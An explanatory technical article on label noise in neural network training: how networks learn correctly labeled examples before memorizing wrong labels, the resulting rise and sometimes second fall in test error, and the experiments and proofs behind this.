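# Learning clean examples before memorizing mislabeled ones, and the mid-training rise in test error

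## Label noise, memorization and the three phases of test error

Label noise is the presence of wrong labels in a model's training data. Neural networks trained on such data usually fit the correctly labeled examples first and memorize the wrong labels later, after seeing them enough times. During this later stretch, their error on new data often rises, and in some runs it then falls again. How long to train on labels that nobody has fully checked therefore depends on where the run is in this sequence.

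The simplest setting is classification. A *training set* is a collection of examples, say photographs, each with a *label* that names its class, say "dog". For each photograph, the network outputs a probability for every class, and its prediction is the class with the highest probability. A *loss* function measures the mismatch between those probabilities and the label as a number. Training adjusts the network's weights in many small steps, each using a small batch of examples, to reduce the average loss. An *epoch*, or pass, is one run through the whole training set, and training may take hundreds of epochs. *Training error* is the share of training examples on which the prediction differs from the label, and *test error* is the same share on examples not used in training. Accuracy is one minus error.

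Wrong labels get into training sets easily. Crowd workers guess, web crawlers use the text beside a picture as its label, and even specialists find some cases hard. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks*, a survey by Song, Kim and colleagues (2020), cites real-world datasets in which 8.0% to 38.5% of labels are wrong. An example's *given label* is its label in the training set, whether right or wrong. An example is *mislabeled* if its given label differs from its true label, and the *noise rate* is the fraction of training examples that are mislabeled.

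### Noise by chance and noise by pattern

Label noise is random when an example's label depends only on its true class and chance. Song and colleagues describe it with a noise transition matrix, whose entry in row *i* and column *j* is the probability that an example of true class *i* is labeled *j*. In the simplest version, every wrong class is equally likely. In a more realistic version, a dog is more likely to be mislabeled "cat" than "fish". The strictest form of this is pair noise, where all the mislabeled examples of a class get the same wrong label. The noise is still random in these cases because chance determines which particular dogs are mislabeled.

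Systematic label noise follows a pattern in the examples or the annotators. For example, dogs in dark photographs may be labeled as cats, or an annotator who compares two answers may always pick the longer one. Noise is called instance-dependent when the chance of an error depends on the example itself, and *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) treats this kind as the better model of real annotation errors. A network can reproduce a random wrong label only by storing something about that one example, but it can reproduce a systematic one by learning a rule, such as "dark means cat". The network then applies that rule to new data, causing errors that don't look like the result of memorization.

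Random noise is much easier to inject. The experimenter takes a dataset with mostly correct labels, replaces a chosen share of them at random, and keeps the originals. The experimenter does this only once, before training starts, because if the replacements changed from epoch to epoch, the model would have no fixed wrong labels to memorize.

Papers choose the replacement label in two ways, which produce different noise rates when the same share of examples is relabeled. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, draw a uniformly random *incorrect* label, so "20% label noise" means that 20% of the labels are wrong. *Unraveling the Enigma of Double Descent* (2023) draws from all the classes, including the true one. With ten classes, one relabeled example in ten then gets its own label back, so relabeling 20% of the examples leaves only about 18% wrong. Baygorrea and Gomes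 (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, note that relabeling a share ρ over N classes leaves about ρ(N − 1)/N wrong. Relabeling 20% therefore leaves 19.8% wrong with a hundred classes, but only 10% with two. As *Unraveling the Enigma of Double Descent* points out, injected noise also adds to any errors already in the dataset, which these rates don't include.

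### Counting what the network has memorized

An experimenter who has the original labels can check what the network predicts for each mislabeled training example. The *memorized fraction* is the share of these examples for which the network predicts the wrong given label, and the *retained fraction* is the share for which it predicts the true label. For example, if a photograph of a dog is labeled "truck", a prediction of "truck" counts toward the memorized fraction and a prediction of "dog" counts toward the retained fraction. The two fractions can add up to less than 100%, because the network may predict a third class, such as "horse". With only two classes, they always add up to 100%.

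A low memorized fraction can come from luck alone. A network that guesses at random among ten classes will match a tenth of the wrong labels. Baygorrea and Gomes therefore define a chance level, the memorized fraction that would result if the predictions did not depend on which examples were mislabeled. It is small when errors are spread evenly and the network mostly predicts the true class. It is larger when the network makes the same mistakes as the noise, such as classifying dogs as cats when the noise also changes dog labels to cat.

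These fractions define two phases of training. In the *early-learning phase*, the network fits the clean examples but mostly not the mislabeled ones. In the *memorization phase*, the memorized fraction rises. Baygorrea and Gomes measure this phase from the epoch at which that fraction reaches 10% to the epoch at which it reaches 90%.

Both fractions require the true labels, which practitioners rarely have. Training accuracy, measured against the given labels, requires nothing extra, and a simple piece of bookkeeping connects it to the memorized fraction:

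training accuracy = (1 − noise rate) × accuracy on clean examples + noise rate × memorized fraction

The identity holds exactly at every epoch because it only splits the training examples into clean and mislabeled groups and counts how many predictions match the given labels in each. In a training set of 50,000 images with 20% wrong labels, 40,000 images are clean and 10,000 are mislabeled. If the network fits 95% of the clean images and has memorized 2% of the wrong labels, it matches the labels of 38,000 clean images and 200 mislabeled ones, so training accuracy is 76.4%.

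A network that fitted every clean image and no wrong label would have 80% training accuracy. Any value above 80% therefore proves that memorization has begun and sets a minimum for its extent. At 85%, the network matches the given labels on 42,500 images. At most 40,000 of those are clean, so it must have memorized at least 2,500 wrong labels, a quarter of the total. Luck cannot explain an excess of that size. *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2020) proves that under random noise, no classifier's expected agreement with freshly drawn noisy labels can exceed one minus the noise rate, provided that the true label remains the most likely one for each class.

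Training accuracy below the 80% line, however, does not rule out memorization. A network that fits 90% of the clean images and has already memorized 30% of the wrong labels has a training accuracy of 78%. The line also depends on how the noise was added. If 20% of the labels were redrawn at random from all ten classes, some of those will be correct by chance, and the line is at about 82%.

Training can continue until the network fits every given label, including the wrong ones, which is called *interpolation*. The memorized fraction is then 100% and the retained fraction is zero. In practice, researchers accept a threshold, such as the 99.9% training accuracy that Baygorrea and Gomes require.

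### Fall, rise and sometimes a second fall

In the first phase, test error falls, usually steeply, because most of what the network learns from clean examples also applies to new examples.

In the second phase, test error rises as the network memorizes mislabeled examples. Chen and colleagues illustrate the harm with a toy case that has eight possible inputs, four in each of two classes, where every label has a one-in-four chance of being wrong. If the training set holds one copy of each input and two of the eight labels are wrong, a classifier that fits all eight labels repeats both mistakes and is wrong on a quarter of new data. Now suppose the training set holds four copies of each input, one of them mislabeled. The classifier cannot give two answers to the same input, so it fits the labels best by predicting the majority label, which is always correct here. Photographs almost never repeat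 exactly, so a large network can fit every wrong label without contradiction.

In the third phase, test error falls again, although the network still reproduces the wrong labels on the training images. Test error thus falls, rises and falls again as one model trains longer, a pattern Nakkiran and colleagues named *epoch-wise double descent*. The rise between the two falls is the *error hump*, best known from runs on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes.

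Many runs show only the first two phases. *When and how epochwise double descent happens* (Stephenson and Lee, 2021) distinguishes four kinds of test-error curve. Error may fall throughout, or it may fall, rise and level off above its minimum. It may also fall, rise and fall again, ending either below the first minimum or above it. Waiting for a second fall is worthwhile only if it takes error below the first minimum.

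This complicates *early stopping*, the common practice of ending training where error on held-out data is lowest. A typical rule stops the run once held-out error has failed to improve for a fixed, fairly small number of epochs, so training ends after the first minimum and before the second. Until the second fall starts, it can be impossible to tell from the curve whether error will fall again.

### Test loss, test error and the labels that do the scoring

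Many training plots show test loss instead of test error, and the two can move in opposite directions. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the label. The loss is 0.01 when that probability is 99%, 0.69 when it is 50%, and 6.9 when it is 0.1%. It is larger for a confident mistake than for a hesitant one and has no upper limit, whereas error counts every mistake once.

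Suppose that early in training a network classifies 90 of 100 test images correctly, assigning the true class a probability of 90% on each of them and 20% on the other ten. Its average test loss is 0.26. Later it classifies 92 correctly, assigning the true class a probability of 99% on each of them but only 0.1% on the other eight. Test error has dropped from 10% to 8%, but average test loss has more than doubled, to 0.56.

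Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) observe in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can lower the training loss further only by becoming more confident, which also makes it more confident in its mistakes on new data. In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) prove a version of this for linear classifiers trained on data that a flat boundary can separate perfectly. The boundary slowly approaches the position that leaves the widest margin between the classes, while the weights keep growing roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps. Increasing the weights without changing their direction changes the confidence of a prediction but not the predicted class. If the final boundary misclassifies even one held-out example, held-out loss must therefore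 grow without limit, possibly while held-out error improves. Soudry and colleagues advise watching the error when deciding when to stop training.

Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) propose a less drastic remedy in *Rethinking Early Stopping*. They split the loss into calibration error, which measures over- and underconfidence, and refinement error, which measures how well the predictions distinguish the classes. The two reach their minima at different times, so the epoch with the lowest total loss minimizes neither. Calibration is easy to correct after training by rescaling the probabilities with a single number fitted on held-out data, without changing the predicted classes. They therefore choose the epoch by refinement error alone.

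Loss can also rise without accuracy falling outside image classification. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) explains that a language model's accuracy on a multiple-choice test depends on how the losses of the options compare, not on their absolute size. A reward model, which scores responses, learns from pairs in which an annotator preferred one response. It is accurate on a pair whenever the preferred response gets the higher score, even if the difference is small. A rise in test loss alone is therefore not evidence of an error hump.

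Test error depends on whether the test labels are clean or noisy. Experimenters who inject noise usually leave the test labels clean, so test error measures how often the model gets the true class wrong. In practice, held-out data tends to be as noisy as the training data. This does little harm if the noise is random and spread evenly over the wrong classes because, as Nakkiran and colleagues note, the noisy test error curve is then a linear rescaling of the clean one. With ten classes and 20% noise, the noisy test error is 20% plus about 0.78 times the clean test error. A perfect classifier therefore has a noisy test error of 20%, a clean error of 10% becomes about 28%, and a hump in the curve stays at the same point in training but looks about a fifth lower. Chen and colleagues prove more generally that, under the random noise their theorem assumes, a classifier whose accuracy on noisy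 labels approaches the maximum also approaches the perfect classifier. They calculate that, with 99% probability, accuracy measured on 1,000 noisy held-out examples overstates accuracy on the noisy distribution by at most 4.8 percentage points. That margin is small enough to tell a poor model from a decent one, but it is larger than a hump of two or three points.

Supposedly clean test sets also contain label errors. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) estimates that, on average, at least 3.3% of the labels are wrong across ten popular test sets. Wrong labels at this rate matter much more for a model with 5% error than for one with 30%. In *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), an audit of vision benchmarks, 42% to 48% of the errors counted against the five most accurate models were on images flagged as mislabeled.

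Systematic noise that the training and test labels share is worse, because a model can raise its test score by learning the wrong labels. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) examines a benchmark of scanned documents and finds that about 10.5% of its labels are wrong. A model that scores 98.8% on it must be reproducing most of the wrong test labels. On a test set like that, test error can keep falling while the model gives more wrong answers.

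## Random-label experiments of 2016 and 2017

Researchers noticed that networks learn clean examples before mislabeled ones while debating why networks with far more weights than training examples work on new data. The textbook explanation was limited *capacity*, roughly the range of functions a model can represent. A model that fits the given labels but could not fit arbitrary ones has probably found a real regularity. Large networks have enormous capacity in theory, so the usual defense of this explanation was that the training procedure or *regularization* (any technique that discourages complicated solutions) kept them from using most of it.

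### Fitting random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested this defense in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They replaced every training label with a randomly drawn class and trained the same network architecture with the same settings. Random labels have no connection to the images, so nothing a network learns from them can help on new images. If something in training kept the network's capacity low, it should have failed to fit these labels, or at least fit them much more slowly.

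On CIFAR-10, with its 50,000 training images, neither happened. Zhang and colleagues used small versions of Inception and AlexNet, two convolutional designs (networks that apply the same small filters across the whole image), and fully connected networks with one or three hidden layers of 512 units. They also ran Inception without batch normalization, a step that rescales the signals inside the network. These are their results without regularization:

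| Network | Weights | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small Inception, no batch normalization | 1,649,402 | 82.00% | 100% | 10.12% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
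| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

All five networks reached 100% training accuracy on the true labels too. Training accuracy was therefore almost the same with true and random labels, but test accuracy after training on random labels was 10%, as expected from guessing. Bansal, Kaplun and Barak (2020) wrote in *Understanding generalization requires rethinking deep learning?* that a network's training performance may reveal "nothing at all" about its performance on new examples.

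The result also held on the larger ImageNet dataset, which has 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. The full-size Inception V3 network matched 95.20% of the random labels, using settings chosen for the true ones. Its test accuracy was 0.11%, about the same as the 0.1% expected from guessing. Zhang and colleagues also kept the true labels but shuffled the images' pixels or replaced the images with noise, and the networks still fitted the training set.

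Random labels took longer to fit than true ones, but only by what Zhang and colleagues call a small constant factor. The axis for fitting time in their CIFAR-10 plot ends at four times the time for true labels. With random labels, the loss hardly changed at first, but after several passes through the training data the network began to fit the labels and then finished quickly.

This was bad news for theories based on capacity. One standard measure, *Rademacher complexity*, is close to a formal version of the experiment. For a two-class problem, label each of the *n* training examples +1 or −1 by coin flip, find the function *h* within the model's range that agrees best with those labels, and average the agreement over many rounds of coin flips:

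complexity = average over random labels σ of [ maximum over *h* of (1/*n*) Σ σᵢ *h*(xᵢ) ]

A model that can match every set of coin flips has a complexity of 1, the maximum. The theory bounds the gap between training and test error by an amount that grows with this complexity, and at 1 the bound is too loose to rule anything out. Zhang and colleagues argue that their networks are near the maximum. They also prove that a network with one hidden layer and 2*n* + *d* weights can fit any labels on *n* examples of *d* input values each. For their CIFAR-10 images, cropped to 28 by 28 pixels in three colors, that comes to 102,352 weights, less than a tenth of the number in the smallest network in the table.

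*Uniform stability*, another standard explanation, measures how much the trained model can change when a single training example changes. It does not depend on the labels, so it has the same value whether the network reaches 86% test accuracy or 10%. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues republished the work in 2021 as *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization*, which states the general principle that a measure with the same value on natural and randomized data cannot explain success on new data.

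Regularization did not limit the networks' capacity enough to explain their test accuracy either. Small Inception reached 89.05% test accuracy with random cropping and *weight decay*, a penalty on large weights, and 85.75% without them, so most of its accuracy did not depend on either. With weight decay at its default strength, three of four networks still fitted random labels almost perfectly, while the fourth, AlexNet, failed to converge.

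Zhang and colleagues also randomized only some of the CIFAR-10 labels. The networks again fitted the whole training set, and their final test error rose steadily with the share of random labels. They concluded that a network can capture the remaining signal and also fit the noise by brute force. But they plotted test error only after the fit was complete, so we can't tell from these results whether the networks learned the signal or fitted the noise first.

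### Real data compared with noise

Seven months later, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) replied in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* that a network able to memorize noise does not necessarily memorize when its data contain patterns. Krueger, Ballas and colleagues presented an earlier version of the work in a poster, *Deep Nets Don't Learn via Memorization*. They wrote that the 2016 experiments had looked for similarities between training on real data and on noise, while theirs looked for differences. They took memorization to mean whatever networks do when trained on noise. The noise was either random labels or random inputs, meaning pixel noise with the same mean and variance as the real images.

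The first experiment measured how much examples differ in difficulty. If a network memorizes by brute force, every example should be about equally hard, but if it learns patterns, the examples that fit those patterns should be easier. Arpit and colleagues trained a fully connected network 100 times for one epoch each, with new starting weights and a new order of examples each time. They counted how often the network misclassified each of 1,000 examples. Krueger and colleagues give the dataset as CIFAR-10 in their poster.

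On real data, the network consistently got many examples right and many others wrong across runs. On random inputs, the examples differed no more than chance would produce. For example, if every example had a 50% chance of being right in each run, about 96% would be right in 40 to 60 of the 100 runs, and practically none in 95. With random labels on real images, the differences were smaller than on real data but larger than chance would produce. Arpit and colleagues took this as a sign that the network uses shared patterns even with random labels, perhaps because some similar images happen to get the same label.

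A second experiment measured *loss sensitivity*, the average effect that a small change to one training example would have on the loss later in training. Only some examples had a large effect when the data were 1,000 handwritten digits from the MNIST collection, but nearly all did when the data were random. One would expect this if the network learns real digits through patterns they share, because any typical "7" can then stand in for another, whereas the network can learn a random label only from the example that has it.

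Fitting times supported the same conclusion. With network size held constant, adding examples lengthened the time to 100% training accuracy much more when some of the inputs were noise. This qualifies the "small constant factor" reported in 2016, which applied to datasets of fixed size. On MNIST, the best held-out accuracy required a larger network when the training set contained noise, contrary to the textbook advice to restrict capacity when data are noisy. Arpit and colleagues suggest that extra capacity lets a network fit the noise without disturbing what it has learned from real data. On CIFAR-10 with random labels, however, they found no relation between capacity and held-out accuracy.

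### Accuracy that peaks early, and the critical sample ratio

Arpit and colleagues followed clean and mislabeled examples through the same run, which none of the experiments described above did. They randomized between 20% and 80% of the labels in MNIST and CIFAR-10 and tracked accuracy on the training set and on held-out data. Held-out accuracy peaked before training accuracy was high, in the early-learning phase, then fell in the memorization phase as the network fit the random labels. The peak was lower when more labels were random.

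The 2017 paper shows this only as curves, but Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025), in *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, give numbers for a similar run. They trained a fully connected network on MNIST after replacing 80% of the labels with random draws from all ten classes, which left about 72% of the labels wrong. The network classified more than 90% of the test digits correctly at its best epoch, but only 34% at the end of training. It could exceed 90% because the true class was still by far the most common label for each digit, and early in training the network followed the most common label. Among the images of a "7", for example, about 28% still had the label "7", while each of the nine other labels covered only 8%.

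Researchers have since found the two phases many times on standard image benchmarks. Baygorrea and Gomes saw them on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing pictures. *Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking* (Pan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used a version of CIFAR-10 in which about 40% of the labels were wrong, with the errors made by human annotators rather than generated at random. There, too, training at first pushed predictions most strongly toward the true class, and only later toward the annotators' wrong label.

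Arpit and colleagues also wanted to know whether the function a network computes becomes more complicated as it turns from patterns to noise. Their measure is the *critical sample ratio*. An example x is a critical sample if some input x̂ close to it gets a different predicted class, where "close" means that no pixel differs by more than a small amount *r*:

critical sample ratio = number of critical samples / number of examples checked

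They set *r* to 0.3 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255, which is too small a change for a person to notice. They reasoned that a complicated function cuts the space of images into many regions, so more images lie near a boundary between two classes. They searched for x̂ around each image by following the gradient, with some added randomness to avoid getting stuck. The search can miss an x̂ that exists, so the measured ratio is a lower bound. They measured the ratio on held-out images because training keeps pushing the training images away from the boundaries even after the network classifies them correctly.

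The ratio rose gradually during training and then leveled off on both real data and noise, but it ended higher on noise. In the runs with partly random labels, it climbed steeply as the network moved from fitting real data to fitting noise. So by this measure, which counts only boundaries very close to actual images, the functions became more complicated. Arpit and colleagues tried other values of *r* and reached the same conclusions.

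### Dropout and other regularizers

In the last experiment, Arpit and colleagues tested six regularization techniques at many strengths, including weight decay, noise added to the inputs, and *dropout*, which switches off a random share of the network's units at each training step. They trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with real labels and, separately, with random ones. For each technique, they compared final training accuracy on random labels with the best held-out accuracy on real data, because a useful regularizer makes random labels harder to fit without reducing held-out accuracy.

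Arpit and colleagues showed that well-tuned regularization can greatly slow memorization of random labels with little harm to learning from real data. Dropout did this best, especially together with adversarial training, which adds inputs altered slightly to make the network misclassify them. This is compatible with the 2016 results of Zhang and colleagues, who tested whether ordinary regularization makes memorization impossible. It does not, since Inception V3 still matched 91.18% of ImageNet's random labels with dropout and weight decay on. Arpit and colleagues compared entirely random labels with entirely real ones, so their experiment is only indirect evidence about a training set that mixes the two. There, the same dropout rate has to limit memorization of the wrong labels while still allowing the network to learn the difficult clean examples.

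### "Patterns first" and "clean examples first"

The 2017 experiments established that networks fit regular data sooner than random data and learn simple functions before complicated ones. Later papers often restate this as a claim about the order in which networks learn individual examples. For instance, *ChronoSelect* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the finding as networks learning clean examples first, and connects it to the rule that an example with a consistently small loss is very probably labeled correctly.

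That is a much stronger claim, and the first experiment of Arpit and colleagues counts against it. Across runs, the network consistently misclassified some real images with their ordinary labels after one epoch. The early peak in held-out accuracy does not support the claim either. Accuracy peaks when the harm from newly memorized labels begins to outweigh the benefit from newly fitted clean examples, and the network may still have many clean examples left to learn at that point.

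In a later paper, *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018) recorded when a network first classified each CIFAR-10 training image correctly and how often it later got the image wrong. About 31% of the images were not forgotten in any of five runs. The network was more likely to first get the other images right late in training, and the most forgotten ones tended to look unusual, such as a truck against a brown background. The number of times an image was forgotten correlated at 0.89 between runs, so an image's difficulty depends mostly on the image rather than on chance in one run.

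When a training set contains wrong labels, hard clean examples are difficult to tell from mislabeled ones. Pan and colleagues averaged each image's loss over the first 30 epochs and found correctly labeled dogs with averages above 1.2, which corresponds to a probability of at most about 30% for "dog". Cats mislabeled as dogs had similar losses. They point out that early in training, confidence in the true class usually rises fastest, but on a hard image it can rise fastest and still be low. *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (2026) compares two images of harmless moles, a hard one with the correct label and one mislabeled as melanoma. The network's uncertainty about the two changed in nearly the same way throughout training.

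A network can also learn some mislabeled examples before some clean ones. *Fisher Rank Inflation* (2026) finds that, at a single point in training, networks have already closely fitted some wrong labels while the hardest clean examples still have a high loss. Stopping training early to avoid memorization therefore also keeps the network from learning some correct labels, mostly on unusual examples, and probably still leaves a few wrong ones memorized.

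A network can also learn patterns when there are no clean examples. Baygorrea and Gomes replaced every MNIST label with a randomly chosen incorrect one. Test accuracy fell to 0.5%, far below the 10% expected from guessing. The only pattern left in such data is that an image of a "7" is never labeled "7", and the network had learned it. When wrong labels follow a pattern, a network can learn them early, in some settings as early as the correct ones.

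## Following mislabeled images through training, and why they are fitted late

Plotting clean and mislabeled training images separately shows the order in which a network learns them during a single run. Liu, Niles-Weed and colleagues (2020) did this in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, using a ResNet-34, a 34-layer convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. They flipped 40% of the labels at random, though their formula for the noise allows a flipped label to land on the true class again, which would leave about 36% wrong. For each mislabeled image, they recorded whether the network predicted the true class, the incorrect label or another class.

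Early in training, the network predicted the true class for many of the mislabeled images, although it had been trained on those images only with wrong labels. Later, its predictions changed to the wrong labels, and by the end it had memorized them. Language models can go through the same sequence. In *Reason to Rote* (2025), a model was trained on addition problems, some with wrong sums. By step 4,000, it gave the right sum for nearly all of the mislabeled problems, and only then began to memorize the wrong sums.

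### Timing on MNIST

Liu and colleagues show their result as curves, while Baygorrea and Gomes give epoch-by-epoch numbers for a smaller network. It has two hidden layers of 512 units, and they trained it on the 60,000 MNIST digits for 200 epochs. They drew every replacement label from the nine incorrect classes, so the stated noise rates are exact. The table shows averages over ten runs at each rate.

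| Noise rate | Retained fraction at epoch 5 | Best test accuracy | Epoch of best test accuracy | Epoch when memorized fraction reaches 10% | 50% | 90% | Final test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 96.3% | 97.3% | 5.6 | 11.0 | 18.2 | 44.2 | 85.5% |
| 40% | 95.7% | 96.5% | 4.9 | 12.0 | 20.1 | 44.5 | 65.9% |
| 60% | 93.8% | 94.8% | 4.1 | 11.8 | 20.9 | 49.8 | 43.0% |
| 80% | 82.8% | 86.3% | 3.1 | 10.3 | 23.2 | 71.8 | 20.0% |

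At epoch 5, the memorized fraction was 3% or less at every noise rate. Measured against their true labels, the network's accuracy on the mislabeled training digits was close to its best test accuracy, with a gap of about one percentage point at noise rates up to 60%. Five passes over the wrong labels had therefore hardly changed the network's predictions for those digits.

Memorization began around epochs 10 to 12 and was half complete around epochs 18 to 23. The remaining wrong labels took much longer. At 20% noise, the memorized fraction rose from 10% to 50% in about seven epochs, but needed another 26 to reach 90%. Many digits also went through an intermediate stage where the network predicted neither the true class nor the given label. At 80% noise, 36% of the mislabeled digits were in this stage around epoch 16, but only 3% were at the end.

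Test accuracy peaked between epochs 3 and 6, before memorization began by the 10% criterion. That criterion is fairly coarse, since at 20% noise it is met only once 1,200 mislabeled digits are memorized. Still, anyone who waits for clear signs of memorization before stopping training will stop too late. Before those signs appear, the wrong labels are probably already shifting the network's probabilities enough to change its predictions for some borderline test digits, but not for most of the mislabeled digits.

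By the end of training, test accuracy had fallen to roughly the share of clean labels. A classifier that copied the label of one similar training digit, even if that label was wrong, would score about the same.

None of these noisy runs reached interpolation in 200 epochs, and the memorized fraction ended between 96% and 98%. The cause seems to be the training procedure rather than the network. These runs used Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight, with a constant learning rate (the overall scale of the steps). Doubling the training time to 400 epochs at 80% noise did not lead to interpolation either. When Baygorrea and Gomes switched to stochastic gradient descent with momentum, which steps against the gradient of each batch and carries over part of the previous steps, every run interpolated. The median epoch was between 113 and 122 on noisy labels and 18 on clean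 ones. Adam also reached interpolation at noise rates up to 60% when the learning rate shrank over the run. Epoch counts like those in the table therefore depend on the training setup, and only the order of events is likely to carry over to another one.

### How the gradient treats a wrong label

The usual explanation for this order starts from the gradient of the cross-entropy loss. A classifier computes a score for each class, and a function called *softmax* turns the scores into probabilities. Write **y** for the given label as a list of numbers, with 1 for the labeled class and 0 for every other class, and **p** for the predicted probabilities. Averaged over *n* training examples, the gradient is

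gradient = (1/*n*) Σᵢ Jᵢ (**p**ᵢ − **y**ᵢ)

where Jᵢ describes how each weight affects the scores for example *i*. Training moves the weights against the gradient. Each example therefore pushes its own class scores in proportion to **y**ᵢ − **p**ᵢ, the given label minus the predicted probability, which is called the *residual*. As Liu and colleagues point out, a wrong label affects the gradient only through this residual. It reverses the push on the score of the true class and adds a push toward the wrong one.

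Suppose a training set of dog and cat photographs contains 100 photographs of dogs, 70 labeled "dog" and 30 mislabeled "cat". For now, the network can use only one feature that all 100 share, such as the general look of a dog, so it assigns them all the same probability of "dog", *p*. For the class "dog", each clean photograph has a residual of 1 − *p*, which pulls *p* up, and each mislabeled one has a residual of −*p*, which pulls *p* down.

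| Probability of "dog" | Upward pull of 70 clean photographs | Downward pull of 30 mislabeled ones | Net pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 70 × 0.5 = 35 | 30 × 0.5 = 15 | 20 |
| 0.6 | 70 × 0.4 = 28 | 30 × 0.6 = 18 | 10 |
| 0.7 | 70 × 0.3 = 21 | 30 × 0.7 = 21 | 0 |

At the start, every residual has the same size, 0.5, so the clean photographs have more influence because there are more of them, and the network learns that these photographs show dogs. As *p* rises, the residuals shrink for the clean photographs and grow for the mislabeled ones, until their effects cancel at *p* = 0.7 and *p* stops rising. The network now predicts "dog" for all 100 photographs, which matches every clean label and none of the wrong ones, so the retained fraction is 100% and training accuracy is 70%.

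The loss has fallen only from 0.69 to 0.61, and the shared feature cannot reduce it any further. The rest of the reduction has to come from features found in only one photograph, such as a particular collar or a patch of light in one corner. The network can memorize a mislabeled photograph by increasing the weight on its collar, which lowers the probability of "dog" for that photograph without affecting the other 99.

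The network can learn such features from the first step, but it learns them slowly. If a photograph's own feature is as strong as the shared one, it receives a pull of only 0.5 at the start, because only one example contributes to it. The shared feature receives a net pull of 20, or 40 times as much. By the time the network has learned the shared feature, it has barely begun to learn the individual ones. A mislabeled photograph then has a residual of 0.7 and a clean one only 0.3, so the network adjusts to each mislabeled photograph more than twice as fast as to each clean one. The prediction for a mislabeled photograph changes to "cat" once its probability of "dog" drops below 0.5.

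Liu and colleagues measured this change of balance in their CIFAR-10 run by plotting the residual for the true class separately for clean and mislabeled images. The residuals of the clean images were larger early in training, then shrank below those of the mislabeled images.

The same calculation works with more than two classes. For a group of images with the same features, the predicted probability of each class settles at the fraction of the group that has that label. When 80% of the labels are wrong and the errors are spread evenly over nine classes, the true class settles at 20% and each wrong one at about 9%. This gap is smaller than at lower noise rates, which fits the lower retained fraction at 80% noise in the MNIST table. If more than half of a class had one particular wrong label, the network would learn that label first.

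The MNIST runs allow a rough check of these numbers. Baygorrea and Gomes report the average of the highest predicted probability over the training set. With clean labels, it was 95.8% after one epoch. With 40% noise, it was only 60.7% around epoch 6, close to the 60% at which progress should stop according to the calculation. With 20% noise, it was 73.7% around epoch 4, somewhat below the expected 80%. They took these readings at the peak of a different statistic, so the agreement at 40% may be partly coincidental.

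Real photographs share features in overlapping groups of many sizes, so the argument implies that a network learns widely shared features first and rare ones later, whether or not the labels are correct. Training on other images does little to help the network fit a clean photograph that resembles few of them, so it has to learn that photograph in much the same way as a mislabeled one. This would explain why unusual clean images, like the truck against a brown background, are also fitted late. The argument also depends on the mislabeled photographs having nothing in common apart from being dogs. If most of the 30 were dark, they would share that feature too, and the network could learn "dark means cat" early.

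### A proof for a linear classifier

Liu and colleagues proved a version of this argument for a linear classifier, in which each class score is a weighted sum of the input values and the boundary between two classes is flat. The data form two clusters in *d* dimensions, centered at **v** and −**v**, where **v** has length 1. Each example is its cluster center plus random noise with standard deviation σ in each dimension. Some labels are then redrawn by coin flip, so about half of those are wrong.

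In this setup, the part that distinguishes an example from its neighbors is far larger than the part they share. The cluster centers are 2 apart, while a typical example lies about σ√*d* from its own center, which is much more than 2 when *d* is large. The shared part still has more influence on training at first, because the individual parts point in nearly unrelated directions and mostly cancel in the average over all examples, while the shared parts add up.

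The theorem applies when σ is small enough and the number of dimensions is slightly below the number of examples. More exactly, the ratio *d*/*n* must lie between one minus the noise rate and 1. With a probability that approaches 1 as the dataset and the number of dimensions grow, there is then a time *T*, at least on the order of one divided by the step size, with these properties:

- Up to time *T*, each training step points largely in the direction **v** that separates the true classes. At *T*, the classifier is more accurate on the mislabeled examples than it was at the start. The full proof has this accuracy going from about 50% to more than 99.99%.
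- Between the start and *T*, the residuals of clean examples shrink and those of mislabeled examples grow.
- If training continues indefinitely, the classifier memorizes every wrong label.

The last property depends on the number of dimensions. When there are nearly as many dimensions as examples, some flat boundary almost certainly fits all the given labels, including the wrong ones, and gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss eventually finds such a boundary if one exists.

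The theorem shows that a linear classifier also learns the true classes first and memorizes the wrong labels later, even though its boundary stays flat throughout training. Arpit and colleagues had described early learning as a progression from simple functions to complicated ones, but this order requires neither depth nor an increasingly complex boundary, although both may play a part in real networks.

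Liu and colleagues left extending their result from linear models to neural networks as an open problem. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) proves a similar result for a neural network. At the end of a first stage, the network fits all the clean examples but not the mislabeled ones. In a second stage, as the training loss converges, it still classifies the clean examples correctly but begins to predict the given labels of some mislabeled ones. This proof also compares the strength of a shared signal in the weights with the strength of the noise specific to each example.

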